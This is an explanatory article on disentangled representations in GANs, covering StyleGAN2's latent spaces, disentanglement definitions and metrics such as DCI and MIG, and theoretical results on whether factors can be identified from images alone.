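# Disentangled representations in GANs: latent directions, filters and interpretable units

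## How a GAN makes an image, and which of its parts might be interpretable

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one can turn random numbers into new data, most often images, that resemble a collection of real examples. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014. A GAN trained on photographs of faces produces faces of people who do not exist, without being given a list of what a face contains. These faces differ in nameable ways, such as age or expression, so something inside the network must determine those differences. Researchers have looked for parts of the network that each control one nameable property. They have also looked for disentangled representations, in which, roughly, each component controls one property that no other component controls.

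### The game between generator and discriminator

The generator G takes a list of random numbers, the latent vector z, and returns an image G(z). The numbers in z usually come from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The discriminator D takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is a real one from the training set. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generators, gives the original training objective as a minimax problem over a single quantity V:

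$$\min_G \max_D V, \qquad V = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real } x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{random } z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The first term is an average over real images x and is largest when D gives them scores near 1. The second is an average over generated images and is largest when D gives them scores near 0. Training alternates between slightly changing the weights of D to raise V and slightly changing the weights of G to lower it, which means producing images that D scores as real. The game is in equilibrium when generated images have the same distribution as real ones, and D can then do no better than chance. In practice, programmers usually train G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, because the original second term hardly responds to changes in G early in training.

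In this basic form, V depends only on finished images. It has no term for individual coordinates of z or layers of G, so any order inside the generator is a by-product of training.

Training can also fail through mode dropping, in which the generator omits whole kinds of training image. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, attribute this to the classic discriminator needing only one boundary between real and fake, which lets the generator move all its images barely past that boundary and stop there. They use a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one. On a test set with 1,000 known kinds of image, the classic loss recovered 693 kinds and the relative loss recovered all 1,000, with the same stabilising penalties in both runs. Mode dropping limits what researchers can later find inside a generator, because a combination of properties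 that training left out may have no counterpart there.

### Filters and feature maps

Most of the generators in this literature consist of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer receives a stack of grids of numbers and returns another stack. Write $x_i$ for input grid i, and $w_{ijk}$ for the weight that links input grid i to output grid j at position k of a small window, typically three cells by three. At location p the layer computes

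$$y_j(p) = \sum_i \sum_k w_{ijk}\, x_i(p+k)$$

and then adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. All the weights that share the same j form one filter, and the grid that the filter produces for a given image is its feature map. With 512 input grids, a three-by-three filter has 4,608 weights. Many papers call a filter a unit or a channel.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every location, so a feature map shows where something is as well as how strongly it is present. Suppose one filter in a face generator helps draw mouths. Its feature map would have high values in the lower middle for a face looking straight at the camera, and those values would move left for a face further to the left. A generator computes its feature maps before the final image, and a high value at some location contributes to what the later layers draw there.

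### One latent vector, followed through StyleGAN2

*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues at Nvidia and Aalto University, 2019) introduced StyleGAN2, the generator whose internals are best understood. Its face model has about 30 million trainable weights and turns 512 numbers into an image of 1024×1024 pixels, which is over three million numbers.

1. The program draws z, a vector of 512 Gaussian random numbers.
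2. The mapping network, eight layers in which every output depends on every input, turns z into a second vector of 512 numbers, called w.
3. A set of affine layers, each of which multiplies w by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant, turns w into 26 style vectors of various lengths. Each number in a style vector is a style channel, and it scales one feature map.
4. The picture itself starts from a learned constant, 512 grids of 4×4 numbers, which is the same for every image. Seventeen convolutional layers process it in turn, each with its own style vector, while the resolution doubles eight times, from 4×4 to 1024×1024. The layers become narrower on the way, from 512 filters at the low resolutions to 32 at the highest. The network also adds random noise after the convolutions.
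5. At each of the nine resolutions a further small convolution, labelled tRGB, converts the current feature maps into a colour picture. The network enlarges these pictures and adds them up, and the sum is the image.

Step 4 implies that two faces can differ only through their style vectors and the noise, since every image starts from the same constant. The noise controls few attributes that people would name. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), which introduced the first StyleGAN, varied the noise and held everything else fixed. Individual hairs moved, but identity and pose stayed the same. Attributes such as age and expression therefore have to pass through the style vectors.

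Each stage of this path defines a space where we can look for structure. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) gives the sizes of these spaces for the 1024×1024 model.

| Space | What a point in it is | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Z | the random input z | 512 |
| W | the output w of the mapping network | 512 |
| W+ | 18 separate w vectors, one for each layer | 9,216 |
| S (StyleSpace) | all the style vectors together | 9,088 |

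Z and W have the same number of dimensions in the implementation by Karras and colleagues. W+ isn't used in ordinary sampling, where every layer receives the same w. People use it to mix two images, or to search for a code that reproduces a given photograph, because 18 free vectors can fit a picture more closely than one.

Of the 9,088 style channels, 6,048 act on the feature maps that go into the 17 main convolutions and 3,040 act in the nine tRGB layers. There are 26 style vectors but only 18 copies of w because, from 8×8 upwards, the second convolution at each resolution shares its w with the tRGB layer. In ordinary sampling, the affine layers compute all 9,088 numbers from the same 512, so the resulting style vectors fill at most a 512-dimensional slice of S. Changing a single style channel will usually produce a combination outside that slice, which ordinary sampling would not produce.

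### A face generator with three factors

Suppose a StyleGAN2 is trained on photographs of faces that vary in three properties, called factors of variation: smile, age and glasses. Suppose also that older people in the photographs wear glasses more often than young people. If training succeeds, the generated faces show the same tendency, because training rewards the generator for matching the data, including its correlations.

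Suppose someone wants to make a generated face older without changing anything else. A part of the network that adds wrinkles and glasses together would fit the statistics of the photographs very well, but using it would also add unwanted glasses. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from attributes that often occur together in the data but that a person would want to control separately.

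The separate space W exists partly because of such correlations. In the first StyleGAN paper, Karras and colleagues give the example of a training set that contains men and women with hair of various lengths, but no long-haired men. The distribution of z is fixed in advance and has no gap for the missing combination. The mapping from z to image properties therefore has to bend so that no z produces a long-haired man, and along a bent mapping a straight step in Z tends to change two properties at once. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can shape it to fit the data and undo much of the bending. By the same reasoning, young faces with glasses, which are rare in the example but not absent, would get little room in Z and cause a milder distortion. This argument shows that W *can* be straighter than Z, but how much straighter it is in a trained network has to be measured.

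The same paper offers a first look at where the factors sit. Karras, Laine and Aila took the style vectors for some layers from one face and those for the remaining layers from another:

- Styles copied at 4×4 and 8×8 carried over the pose, the shape of the face, the general hair style and the eyeglasses.
- Styles copied at 16×16 and 32×32 carried over smaller facial features, details of the hair style and whether the eyes were open.
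- Styles copied from 64×64 upwards carried over mainly the colour scheme and fine texture.

So the layers separate properties, at least by scale. But a group of layers is far too coarse to be the part that controls glasses, since the same layers also control pose and face shape.

### Image quality, and where GANs now stand

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones by comparing the distributions of internal features that an image classifier, Inception-v3, computes for each set. A lower FID is better. On FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs of faces, StyleGAN2 reached 2.84, compared with 4.40 for the first StyleGAN.

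FID is only a rough measure even of image quality. Karras and colleagues show two cat generators with an identical FID of 8.53, one of which produces cat-shaped animals noticeably more often than the other. They suspect this is because the classifier used to compute FID relies on texture more than people do. A low FID is also no evidence about how a generator organises its factors internally.

Diffusion models, which start with noise and remove it over many steps, now lead in image generation. *Visual Generation in the New Era* describes GANs as "no longer the frontier paradigm", though still useful for their speed and for fine control through the latent space. The gap in quality on standard tests is small. On 256×256 faces, R3GAN (Huang and colleagues) beat a latent diffusion model, with an FID of 2.75 in one pass against 4.98 in 200. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,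 *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) reports 2.18 for its GAN, against 1.35 for the best multi-step model in its comparison. Other kinds of model can now also generate images in a single pass, and *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports 1.29 for one of these on ImageNet at the same resolution.

The newer GANs also differ from StyleGAN2 in the parts that might be interpretable. R3GAN has no mapping network and no style vectors, and Huang and colleagues call it unsuitable for direct use in image editing because it lacks features for disentangled synthesis. The generator of Hyun and colleagues has no convolutions in its backbone, so it has no filters there in the sense defined above. A vector w still sets a scale for each of its channels. Findings about StyleGAN2 may or may not carry over to these networks.

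### Where an interpretable part might lie

Five kinds of candidate for an interpretable part recur in the literature, and they differ in what one changes and how much of the network the change affects.

- A coordinate of z. There are 512 of them in StyleGAN2. One number varies while the other 511 stay fixed, and the effect passes through the whole network.
- A direction. Here one adds a fixed vector d to the latent code in varying amounts, for example replacing w with w + αd and letting α grow. All 512 coordinates may change together. There are infinitely many directions, so a method has to say how it picks one.
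- A style channel. One scaling factor changes at one layer, everywhere in the image at once, and the rest of S stays as it was.
- A filter. The layer sizes that Wu and colleagues list imply 5,568 filters in the 17 main convolutions. A filter has a map, which allows two things that a coordinate of z does not: one can check whether the high values fall on the glasses, and one can set the map to zero in that region alone and see whether the glasses vanish.
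- A group of filters. Perhaps no single filter draws glasses and a dozen do so together. The possible groups are far too many to try one by one, which again leaves the choice to the method.

These candidates overlap. Most style channels scale the feature map of one filter, and a step along a direction in W changes many style channels at once. The test from the face example applies to all of them. A part that controls glasses should add them to a young face, or remove them from an old one, without changing the age or the smile.

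## What a disentangled representation is and how it is scored

A viewer can see whether an edit that adds glasses to a face also makes it older, but comparing how well two networks avoid such side effects requires a score, and the score depends on how disentanglement is defined. In the definitions in use, each image has K factors of variation, such as age or pose, with values $v_1$ to $v_K$. It also has a code, or representation, which is a list of numbers $c_1$ to $c_L$. In a GAN, the code could be z, w or the style channels. The definitions differ in how they require c to relate to v.

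The set-up assumes that there is a single correct list of factors. Computer-rendered test images have one because a programmer wrote it, but other data may have several. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, give the example of an electric circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Two physical laws relate these quantities, so only two can vary freely, and a code that tracks temperature and current is as correct as one that tracks all four.

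### Three definitions

One definition requires the components of a representation to be statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2025) adds that each latent dimension corresponds to an independent underlying factor.

Another definition requires only that each component carry one factor (modularity) and that each factor sit in one component (compactness). *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier researchers agreed on modularity but were split on compactness. Some scores are also higher when a linear formula can recover every factor from the code (explicitness).

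Higgins and colleagues, then at DeepMind, proposed a definition that starts from transformations instead of factors. They imagine an object on a grid that can move horizontally, move vertically and change colour around a circle of hues. An object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. The transformations form a group G, a set of operations that one can combine and undo, and this group is a product of three smaller ones, $G = G_x \times G_y \times G_c$. Let f be the map from the state of the world to the code. The code is disentangled with respect to this product if two conditions hold:

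- Transforming the world and then computing the code gives the same result as computing the code and then applying a matching transformation to it: $f(g \cdot s) = g \cdot f(s)$ for every state s and every g in G.
- The space of codes splits into subspaces, and each of the smaller groups changes one subspace and leaves the others as they were.

With N positions in each direction and N hues, one code that satisfies both conditions is

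$$f(x, y, c) = \big(u(x),\ u(y),\ u(c)\big), \qquad u(k) = \left(\cos\frac{360^\circ k}{N},\ \sin\frac{360^\circ k}{N}\right)$$

Here u maps a position or a hue to a point on a circle, which takes two numbers to describe, so hue occupies two components. The symmetry-based definition allows this, although it violates strict compactness. The definition does not allow rotations about three axes to be disentangled from one another, though intuition would. Turning an object by 90° about one axis and then about another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order, so the group of 3D rotations is not a product of rotations about three axes. Strictly, the turn and the tilt of a head therefore belong in one subspace, which can still be separate from age.

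All of this concerns codes computed from images, but a GAN does the reverse. Karras and colleagues describe the common goal in a way that suits generators, as a latent space made up of linear subspaces that each control one factor.

### Independent, sparse and interpretable codes

Independent variables can still be entangled. Suppose age a and smile s are independent Gaussians with the same variance. Then (a+s)/√2 and (a−s)/√2 are also independent Gaussians, but both mix age with smile. The theorem that images alone cannot determine the factors is based on this ambiguity. GANs are a practical example, since the coordinates of a Gaussian z are independent by construction, no matter how entangled their effects on the image are.

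Sparsity is also different from disentanglement. A code is sparse if only a few of its components are non-zero for any one image. A code with one component for "old with glasses", one for "young and smiling" and so on is extremely sparse, but every component mixes factors. Conversely, a disentangled code for faces may have few zeros, because every face has an age, a pose and some lighting.

A component that makes any face look like a grandparent is easy to name, but it is not disentangled, because it changes age, hair and glasses together. A representation can also be disentangled but hard to interpret. Suppose the grid is six cells wide. Moving three cells changes whether the column number is odd or even but not its remainder on division by 3, and moving two cells does the reverse. A code with one subspace for each of these properties would satisfy the symmetry-based definition, but hardly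 anyone would call either property a concept. Higgins and colleagues use four positions for a similar example, but the cyclic group of order 4 does not split into a product of smaller groups. They accept that a group can have unnatural decompositions and assume that someone supplies a useful one.

### Age and glasses as correlated factors

A disentangled code can have correlated components, such as age and glasses when older people in the photographs wear glasses more often. Suppose both are numbers and glasses = b × age + e, where e is the part that age does not predict. The code (age, e) has uncorrelated components, but raising age by one unit with e fixed also raises the glasses value by b, which is an unwanted change. The code (age, glasses) allows age to be edited without changing glasses, even though the two are correlated.

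The same problem arises beyond the linear formula. If one component depends only on age, another depends only on glasses, and both can be inverted to recover their factor, then the components can be independent only if age and glasses are independent in the data. So when factors are correlated, one has to choose between independent components and components that each match one factor. Matching is more useful for image editing, and the symmetry-based definition is consistent with this choice because it depends on which changes are possible, not on how often each combination occurs.

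The coordinates of Z are independent, so no two of them can separately represent age and glasses if the generator reproduces the correlation between the two. The coordinates of W don't have to be independent, so W doesn't have this constraint. Karras and colleagues note that the artificial datasets used in disentanglement research contain every combination of factors equally often, which hides the problem.

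Factors can be too strongly correlated to separate. Joshi and colleagues distinguish correlated factors, which can still vary somewhat independently, from factors completely tied together by a formula. If every old person in the photographs wore glasses and no young person did, nothing in the images would distinguish age from glasses. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) add in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that a few examples in which one property appears without the other are enough in principle to separate them.

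### Scores that need known factors

Most disentanglement scores come from work on variational autoencoders (VAEs). In a VAE, an encoder compresses an image into a code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed the most detailed set of scores, called DCI, for disentanglement (D), completeness (C) and informativeness (I). *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) defines the three as follows.

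1. Train a probe, a simple predictor, to recover each factor from the code.
2. Extract from the probe a table of importances. $R_{ij}$ is the contribution of component i to predicting factor j. No entry is negative, and the entries for each factor add up to 1.
3. Rescale the row of each component so that it adds up to 1, $P_{ij} = R_{ij} / \sum_k R_{ik}$, and subtract its entropy, a measure of spread, from 1:

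$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$$

The overall D is the average of the $D_i$, weighted by each component's share of the total importance, so an unused component has no effect. Completeness is the unweighted average over factors of the same formula applied to the columns of R, with logarithms to base L. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

Suppose the only factors are age and glasses, and a component has importances (0.9, 0.1). The entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47, so its disentanglement is about 0.53, a harsh score for a component with 90% of its importance on age. With importances (0.5, 0.5), the entropy is 1 and the disentanglement is 0. The score also depends on the number of factors, K, because K is the base of the logarithm. If the test covers 40 attributes and the other 38 importances are zero, the first component scores 0.91.

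D and C can differ. Suppose two components contribute equally to predicting age, and a third alone predicts glasses. Each component helps predict only one factor, so D = 1, but the completeness for age is 1 − log₃ 2 ≈ 0.37 and the overall C is 0.68. Informativeness is separate from both. Eastwood and colleagues point out that if a code mixes all the factors evenly by a linear formula, a linear probe can recover them perfectly even though D is 0. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports a milder case on dSprites, a set of drawings of simple shapes. β-VAE, which puts a heavier penalty on the code, had the best D (0.305) and C (0.365), but a standard VAE was nearly as informative, so the heavier penalty had mostly changed how the information was arranged in the code.

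The score depends partly on the probe used to compute it. Eastwood and Williams used linear regression with a sparsity penalty, or random forests. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) fitted boosted decision trees on 10,000 images and tested them on 5,000, and *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) still uses the same setup.

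The mutual information gap (MIG) dispenses with a probe. Mutual information measures how much knowing a component reduces the uncertainty about a factor. For each factor, one takes the two most informative components and divides the gap between them by the entropy H of the factor:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{I(c_{(1)}; v_j) - I(c_{(2)}; v_j)}{H(v_j)}$$

Here $c_{(1)}$ and $c_{(2)}$ are the best and second-best components for factor j. A factor split evenly between two components contributes nothing.

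The FactorVAE score, as *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) describes it, is the share of correct guesses about which factor was held fixed in a batch of images. Each batch is generated with one factor fixed and all the others varying. One then encodes the images, rescales each component of the encoding by its usual spread, and guesses the fixed factor from the component that varied least.

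These procedures work when the factors are known. *GDLAM* (2026), for example, computes MIG and DCI for robot actions against seven factors, six for the movement of the robot's hand and one for its gripper. Photographs of faces come with no record of their factors, and it isn't feasible to collect a large set in which the smile stays the same while everything else varies. Karras and colleagues add that the scores require an encoder, which an ordinary GAN lacks. One can train an encoder afterwards, but the scores then depend on both the encoder and the generator.

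The missing encoder is the smaller of the two problems. Every generated image comes with the latent vector that produced it, so only the factor values are missing, and an image classifier can estimate them. Wu and colleagues later used this method to compute DCI scores for the Z, W and S spaces of StyleGAN2.

### Path length and linear separability

In the first StyleGAN paper, Karras and colleagues introduced two measures that need neither an encoder nor known factors. Perceptual path length rests on the observation that interpolating between two latent vectors can produce features that neither endpoint has. To compute it in W, one draws two latent vectors, maps them to $w_1$ and $w_2$, picks a random point t on the straight line between them, and generates the images at t and at t + ε, with ε = 0.0001. The measure is

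$$l_W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\big(\text{image at } t,\ \text{image at } t+\epsilon\big)\right]$$

averaged over 100,000 samples. The distance d compares the internal features of an image classifier, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. In Z the path follows an arc instead of a straight line. A shorter path means smoother change. A variant takes t only at the endpoints, because a straight line in W may pass through regions that ordinary sampling never reaches.

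Linear separability measures how well a flat boundary in the latent space can divide images by an attribute, such as faces with glasses from faces without. Karras and colleagues trained classifiers for 40 attributes, labelled 200,000 generated images and kept the half on which the classifier was most confident. For each attribute, they fitted a linear boundary in the latent space and computed the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which is the uncertainty about the classifier's label Y given the side X of the boundary. The score is the exponential of the sum of these entropies over all 40 attributes, so lower scores are better and 1 is perfect.

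All the values below are for FFHQ faces. "Traditional" means a generator that feeds the latent code in at its first layer only.

| Generator | Space | Path length, full | Path length, endpoints | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | Z | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 902.0 | 170.29 |
| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network | W | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
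| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 283.5 | 285.5 | 9.88 |
| Style-based, 8-layer mapping network | W | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

Within each type of generator, W scores better than Z on all three measures, but the size of the difference depends on which Z it is compared with. In the traditional generator with a mapping network, W is better by a factor of 26 in separability, largely because adding the mapping network made Z far worse. In the style-based generator, separability improves from 9.88 for Z without a mapping network to 3.79 for W. The exponential in the separability score also magnifies differences. Spread over 40 attributes, 9.88 corresponds to about 0.08 bits of remaining uncertainty per attribute and 3.79 to about 0.05, where a coin toss is 1 bit.

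The two measures can also rank generators differently. Before Karras and colleagues added noise inputs to StyleGAN, an intermediate version had a longer full path in W (446.2) than the traditional generator had in Z (412.0), but much better separability (3.61 against 10.78). Adding noise cut the path length to 200.5 and hardly changed separability (3.54). A plausible explanation is that without noise, the latent code also has to determine details such as the position of every hair, so a small step changes many of them at once. Noise inputs that control these details would then shorten the path even if age and glasses became no easier to separate.

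Path length is defined without reference to factors, so a generator that produced the same face for every input would have a path length of 0. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) notes that the measure also reflects image quality. Linear separability refers to attributes, but it fits a boundary for each one separately. If nearly everyone with glasses is old, the boundaries for age and glasses can be almost parallel. Each boundary then separates its own attribute well, but a step across either one changes both age and glasses.

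Both measures are evidence about whether useful directions exist in W, but neither can show whether individual coordinates encode factors. Suppose we multiply every vector in W by an invertible matrix, so that each of the 512 new coordinates is a mixture of all the old ones, and have the generator undo the mixing as its first step. Straight lines stay straight and produce the same images, so the path length doesn't change. Flat boundaries also stay flat, so an ideal linear classifier does equally well.

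### How far the scores can be trusted

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) classifies MIG, DCI and the FactorVAE score as metrics for mutually independent factors. Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when the factors are not independent. They computed codes from known factors by formula, without training a model, so any wrong score had to come from the metric itself. Several of the failures they found are directly relevant to GANs.

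Correlated factors lower D even when the code is disentangled. If age and glasses are correlated, a probe can use either component to predict either factor, and it spreads the importance over both. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each factor to its most correlated component, is instead too high, and rose as high as 0.97 for entangled codes. D can also be perfect when the code has lost 9 of 10 factors, because it only measures the components that remain. Informativeness should fall in that case, which is a good reason to report all three DCI scores. Having more components than factors also distorts D and can raise the score of an entangled code. StyleGAN has far more components than factors, with 512 numbers in W and 40 attributes.

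Different scores can also rank the same models differently, as *From Core to Detail* (2026) shows on Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes. The paper's own model spread each hue evenly over a pair of coordinates. This put it below three VAEs on MIG, but one version of it scored highest on DCI disentanglement, with 0.52 against 0.42 for β-TCVAE. A circle of hues fits naturally into two coordinates, as in the code for the grid world, so here MIG penalises something that the symmetry-based definition allows. On the FactorVAE score, the same version reached 0.80 and the best VAE 0.83, but the VAE's result varied by ±0.15 between training runs, so their order is meaningless. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) warn in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* that such variation makes results from a single run hard to reproduce.

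Some problems with these scores arise when they are computed on individual latent coordinates but the factors lie along other directions. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) first estimates a latent direction for each factor, then computes the FactorVAE score and MIG along those directions. This method is closer to how people edit images with GANs, but it still requires known factors.

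The most serious doubt about these scores is whether a high one means that a concept can be changed without changing others. Mueller and colleagues studied two language models with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a longer list of mostly zero features. Their sentences varied in four known concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. D was high, so most features predicted only one concept, but completeness was low, and a probe generally needed about 10 features to predict a concept as well as it could. They then raised the top feature for each concept to five times its usual maximum and measured the effect on all the concepts. They divided the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in the others. Across the models and autoencoders they tabulated, the average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, so the combined side effects were usually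 larger than the intended effect.

These were small experiments on text, so their numbers can't be assumed to hold for faces, but the reason for the gap still applies. DCI measures what a component predicts, and in correlated data a component can predict glasses without helping to draw them. With a generator, one can check this directly by changing the component and looking at the new image. Wu and colleagues used such edits in Attribute Dependency, their measure for StyleGAN2, which records how much the other attributes change when someone alters one.

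## Whether images alone can determine the factors

Disentanglement scores rate a network after training. Whether training on unlabelled images can be relied on to give a disentangled code is a question of identifiability. Factors are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer, apart from trivial changes. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, define those changes exactly. Two codes z and ẑ count as the same if

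$$\hat z_i = h_i\big(z_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

for every component i, where π reorders the components and each $h_i$ is an invertible function of one number. Listing age before smile, or measuring age in months, doesn't make a new code, but adding age to smile does.

### The rotation argument

The case against identifying factors from images alone has three premises.

1. The basic GAN loss V depends only on finished images, so against any discriminator it is the same for two generators that produce the same images equally often.
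2. A Gaussian latent vector has the same distribution after any rotation, because its density depends only on the length of z, and rotation preserves length.
3. A generator can undo a rotation R in its first layer, with $AR^{-1}$ in place of the layer's matrix A. It then makes from Rz the image that the original makes from z. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) uses this step to show that VAEs with a Gaussian latent vector are not identifiable.

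Suppose a generator has two inputs, the strength of a smile is $z_1$, and age in years is $40 + 15z_2$. A second generator has inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$, also independent standard Gaussians, and first computes

$$z_1 = \frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

This is a rotation by 45°, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two mixtures of age and smile from the previous section. The two generators produce the same faces equally often, but raising $u_1$ by 1 strengthens the smile by 0.71 and adds 10.6 years to the age. Other angles also give generators with the same loss, but only multiples of 90° keep smile and age in separate coordinates.

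A fixed rotation, like any invertible linear mixing of coordinates, preserves straight latent directions. Raising $u_1$ and lowering $u_2$ by the same amount still changes only the smile. If the angle of rotation depends on the length of z, the distribution is still Gaussian, but the direction that controls the smile varies from one face to the next. The loss alone therefore doesn't guarantee useful straight directions either, and if a trained generator has them, something else must have favoured them.

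### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

Replacing the Gaussian with a distribution that has independent, non-Gaussian factors would be enough if images were a linear function of the factors. For example, if z is uniform on a square, rotating it by 45° gives a diamond, which is a different distribution. Independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for separating mixed signals such as several voices in one room, recovers independent factors from a linear mixture if at most one of them is Gaussian.

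Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this fails once the generator can be any non-linear function. Their theorem requires z to have at least two coordinates and a density that is a product of one density per coordinate. There are then infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z and

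$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. Every new coordinate depends on every old one.

The proof constructs f by turning each coordinate into a uniform variable, turning that into a Gaussian, rotating the result with a matrix that has no zero entries, and undoing the first two steps. For example, if the distribution is uniform on the unit square, the centre (0.5, 0.5) corresponds to (0, 0) in the Gaussian space. Raising only the first coordinate to 0.84 moves the Gaussian point to (1, 0). A 45° rotation takes this to (0.71, 0.71), which is (0.76, 0.76) back in the square. A change in one coordinate has become an equal change in both, and the distribution is still uniform on the same square.

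A code that is disentangled with respect to z is therefore entangled with respect to f(z), and the images are the same in both cases. No method that receives only images can determine which of the two is right. The theorem concerns *arbitrary* generative models and covers only independent latent coordinates, though Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend to dependent ones. They conclude that learning needs inductive biases, meaning preferences among solutions that fit equally well. The model needs such a bias to settle on one solution, and the data must have a matching structure for that solution to be right.

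### Twelve thousand trained models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well existing methods did in practice. They took six variants of the VAE, each with an extra penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, and trained each variant on seven data sets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 runs. A random seed fixes the initial weights and other random choices in training. All the models had the same convolutional architecture and ten latent dimensions, and the team computed six disentanglement scores for each.

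The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. On Cars3D, a dataset of rendered cars, a lucky run with a poor penalty strength often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. The penalties mostly made the sampled codes uncorrelated, as intended, so ineffective penalties don't explain the weak results.

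None of the six methods is a GAN, and their penalties need an encoder. The study also didn't vary the architecture, so it couldn't have detected an advantage from a component like StyleGAN's mapping network. The images were mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors. The percentages therefore can't be carried over to GANs, but the theorem still applies to them because it concerns the latent distribution and the images, whatever the training method.

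### Giving the discriminator more than single images

The first premise fails if the discriminator receives extra information. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, studied three kinds of such information: labels for some of the factors, pairs of images that share a known factor, and pairs marked to show which image has more of a known factor. Such pairs can be easier to get than labels. For example, it is easier to photograph different people in the same glasses than to define a scale of glasses styles.

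Suppose we have pairs of photographs with the same smile and different ages. To make a pair, the generator uses one draw of $z_1$ and two draws of $z_2$, and the discriminator compares such pairs with the real ones. The rotated generator uses the same $u_1$ for both images and redraws $u_2$. Its smile factor is $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$, so the two faces smile differently, and the discriminator can detect this.

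Shu and colleagues prove that matching the real pairs guarantees *consistency*, meaning that the smile stays fixed while $z_1$ does. It does not guarantee *restrictiveness*, meaning that changing $z_1$ changes only the smile. Suppose head turn is a third factor, controlled by $z_3$. A generator could use $z_1$ to set the smile, but also rotate $(z_2, z_3)$ by an angle that grows with $z_1$ before using them to set age and head turn. For any fixed smile, ages and head turns would still have the right distribution, so the generated pairs would match the real ones exactly, but changing $z_1$ would also change the age and head turn. Matching pairs for every factor rules this out. The proof assumes that the generator is invertible, which ordinary GAN generators need not be. But when Shu and colleagues trained GANs on five data sets with pairs or rankings for every factor, the mutual information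 gap was consistently high.

Non-linear ICA uses side information that may be less specific, such as a class label or the time of a recording. The factors need only be independent within each group, but their distributions must differ enough between groups. Suppose each image is labelled as a passport photograph or a party photograph, and age and smile are independent within each group. Smiles vary little in passport photographs and a lot in party photographs, while age varies equally in both. If the code is rotated by 45°, the covariance of its two coordinates within a group is half the difference between the variances of age and smile. This can't be zero in both groups, because only the variance of smile changes, so the rotated code violates the assumption of independence. The label doesn't specify either factor, but someone still has to supply it along with the images.

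One can also change the loss without labels, by adding terms that treat latent coordinates individually. InfoGAN and penalties on the generator's derivatives both do this.

### Restricting the generator

The third premise allows any generator that fits. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, instead assume local isometry, which means that a small step in z changes the image by an equally small distance in any direction. If J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to z, the condition is

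$$J^\top J = I$$

The assumption that $J^\top J = I$ doesn't exclude rotations, since $(JR)^\top (JR) = R^\top R = I$. It does exclude the non-linear mixing in the theorem, leaving only a linear mixture, which ICA can undo if the factors are not Gaussian. Horan and colleagues find each image's nearest neighbours, fit a flat patch to each neighbourhood, align the patches into one set of coordinates and then apply ICA. The theorem allows each factor to be rescaled separately, so the factors need not satisfy the condition exactly.

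For their test, they chose two directions in StyleGAN2's W space with recognisable effects, drew the amount of movement along each independently from a uniform distribution, and generated 3,000 images. On one set of cat images that varied in fur colour and pose, the recovered factors had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.39 for an autoencoder given the same images. The method succeeded on all eight sets. This is good evidence that distances between realistic images can reveal the factors. But the researchers had made the factors independent and non-Gaussian, and 3,000 images are a very dense sample of two factors. Photographs of faces vary in many more ways, so nobody can sample all the combinations as densely.

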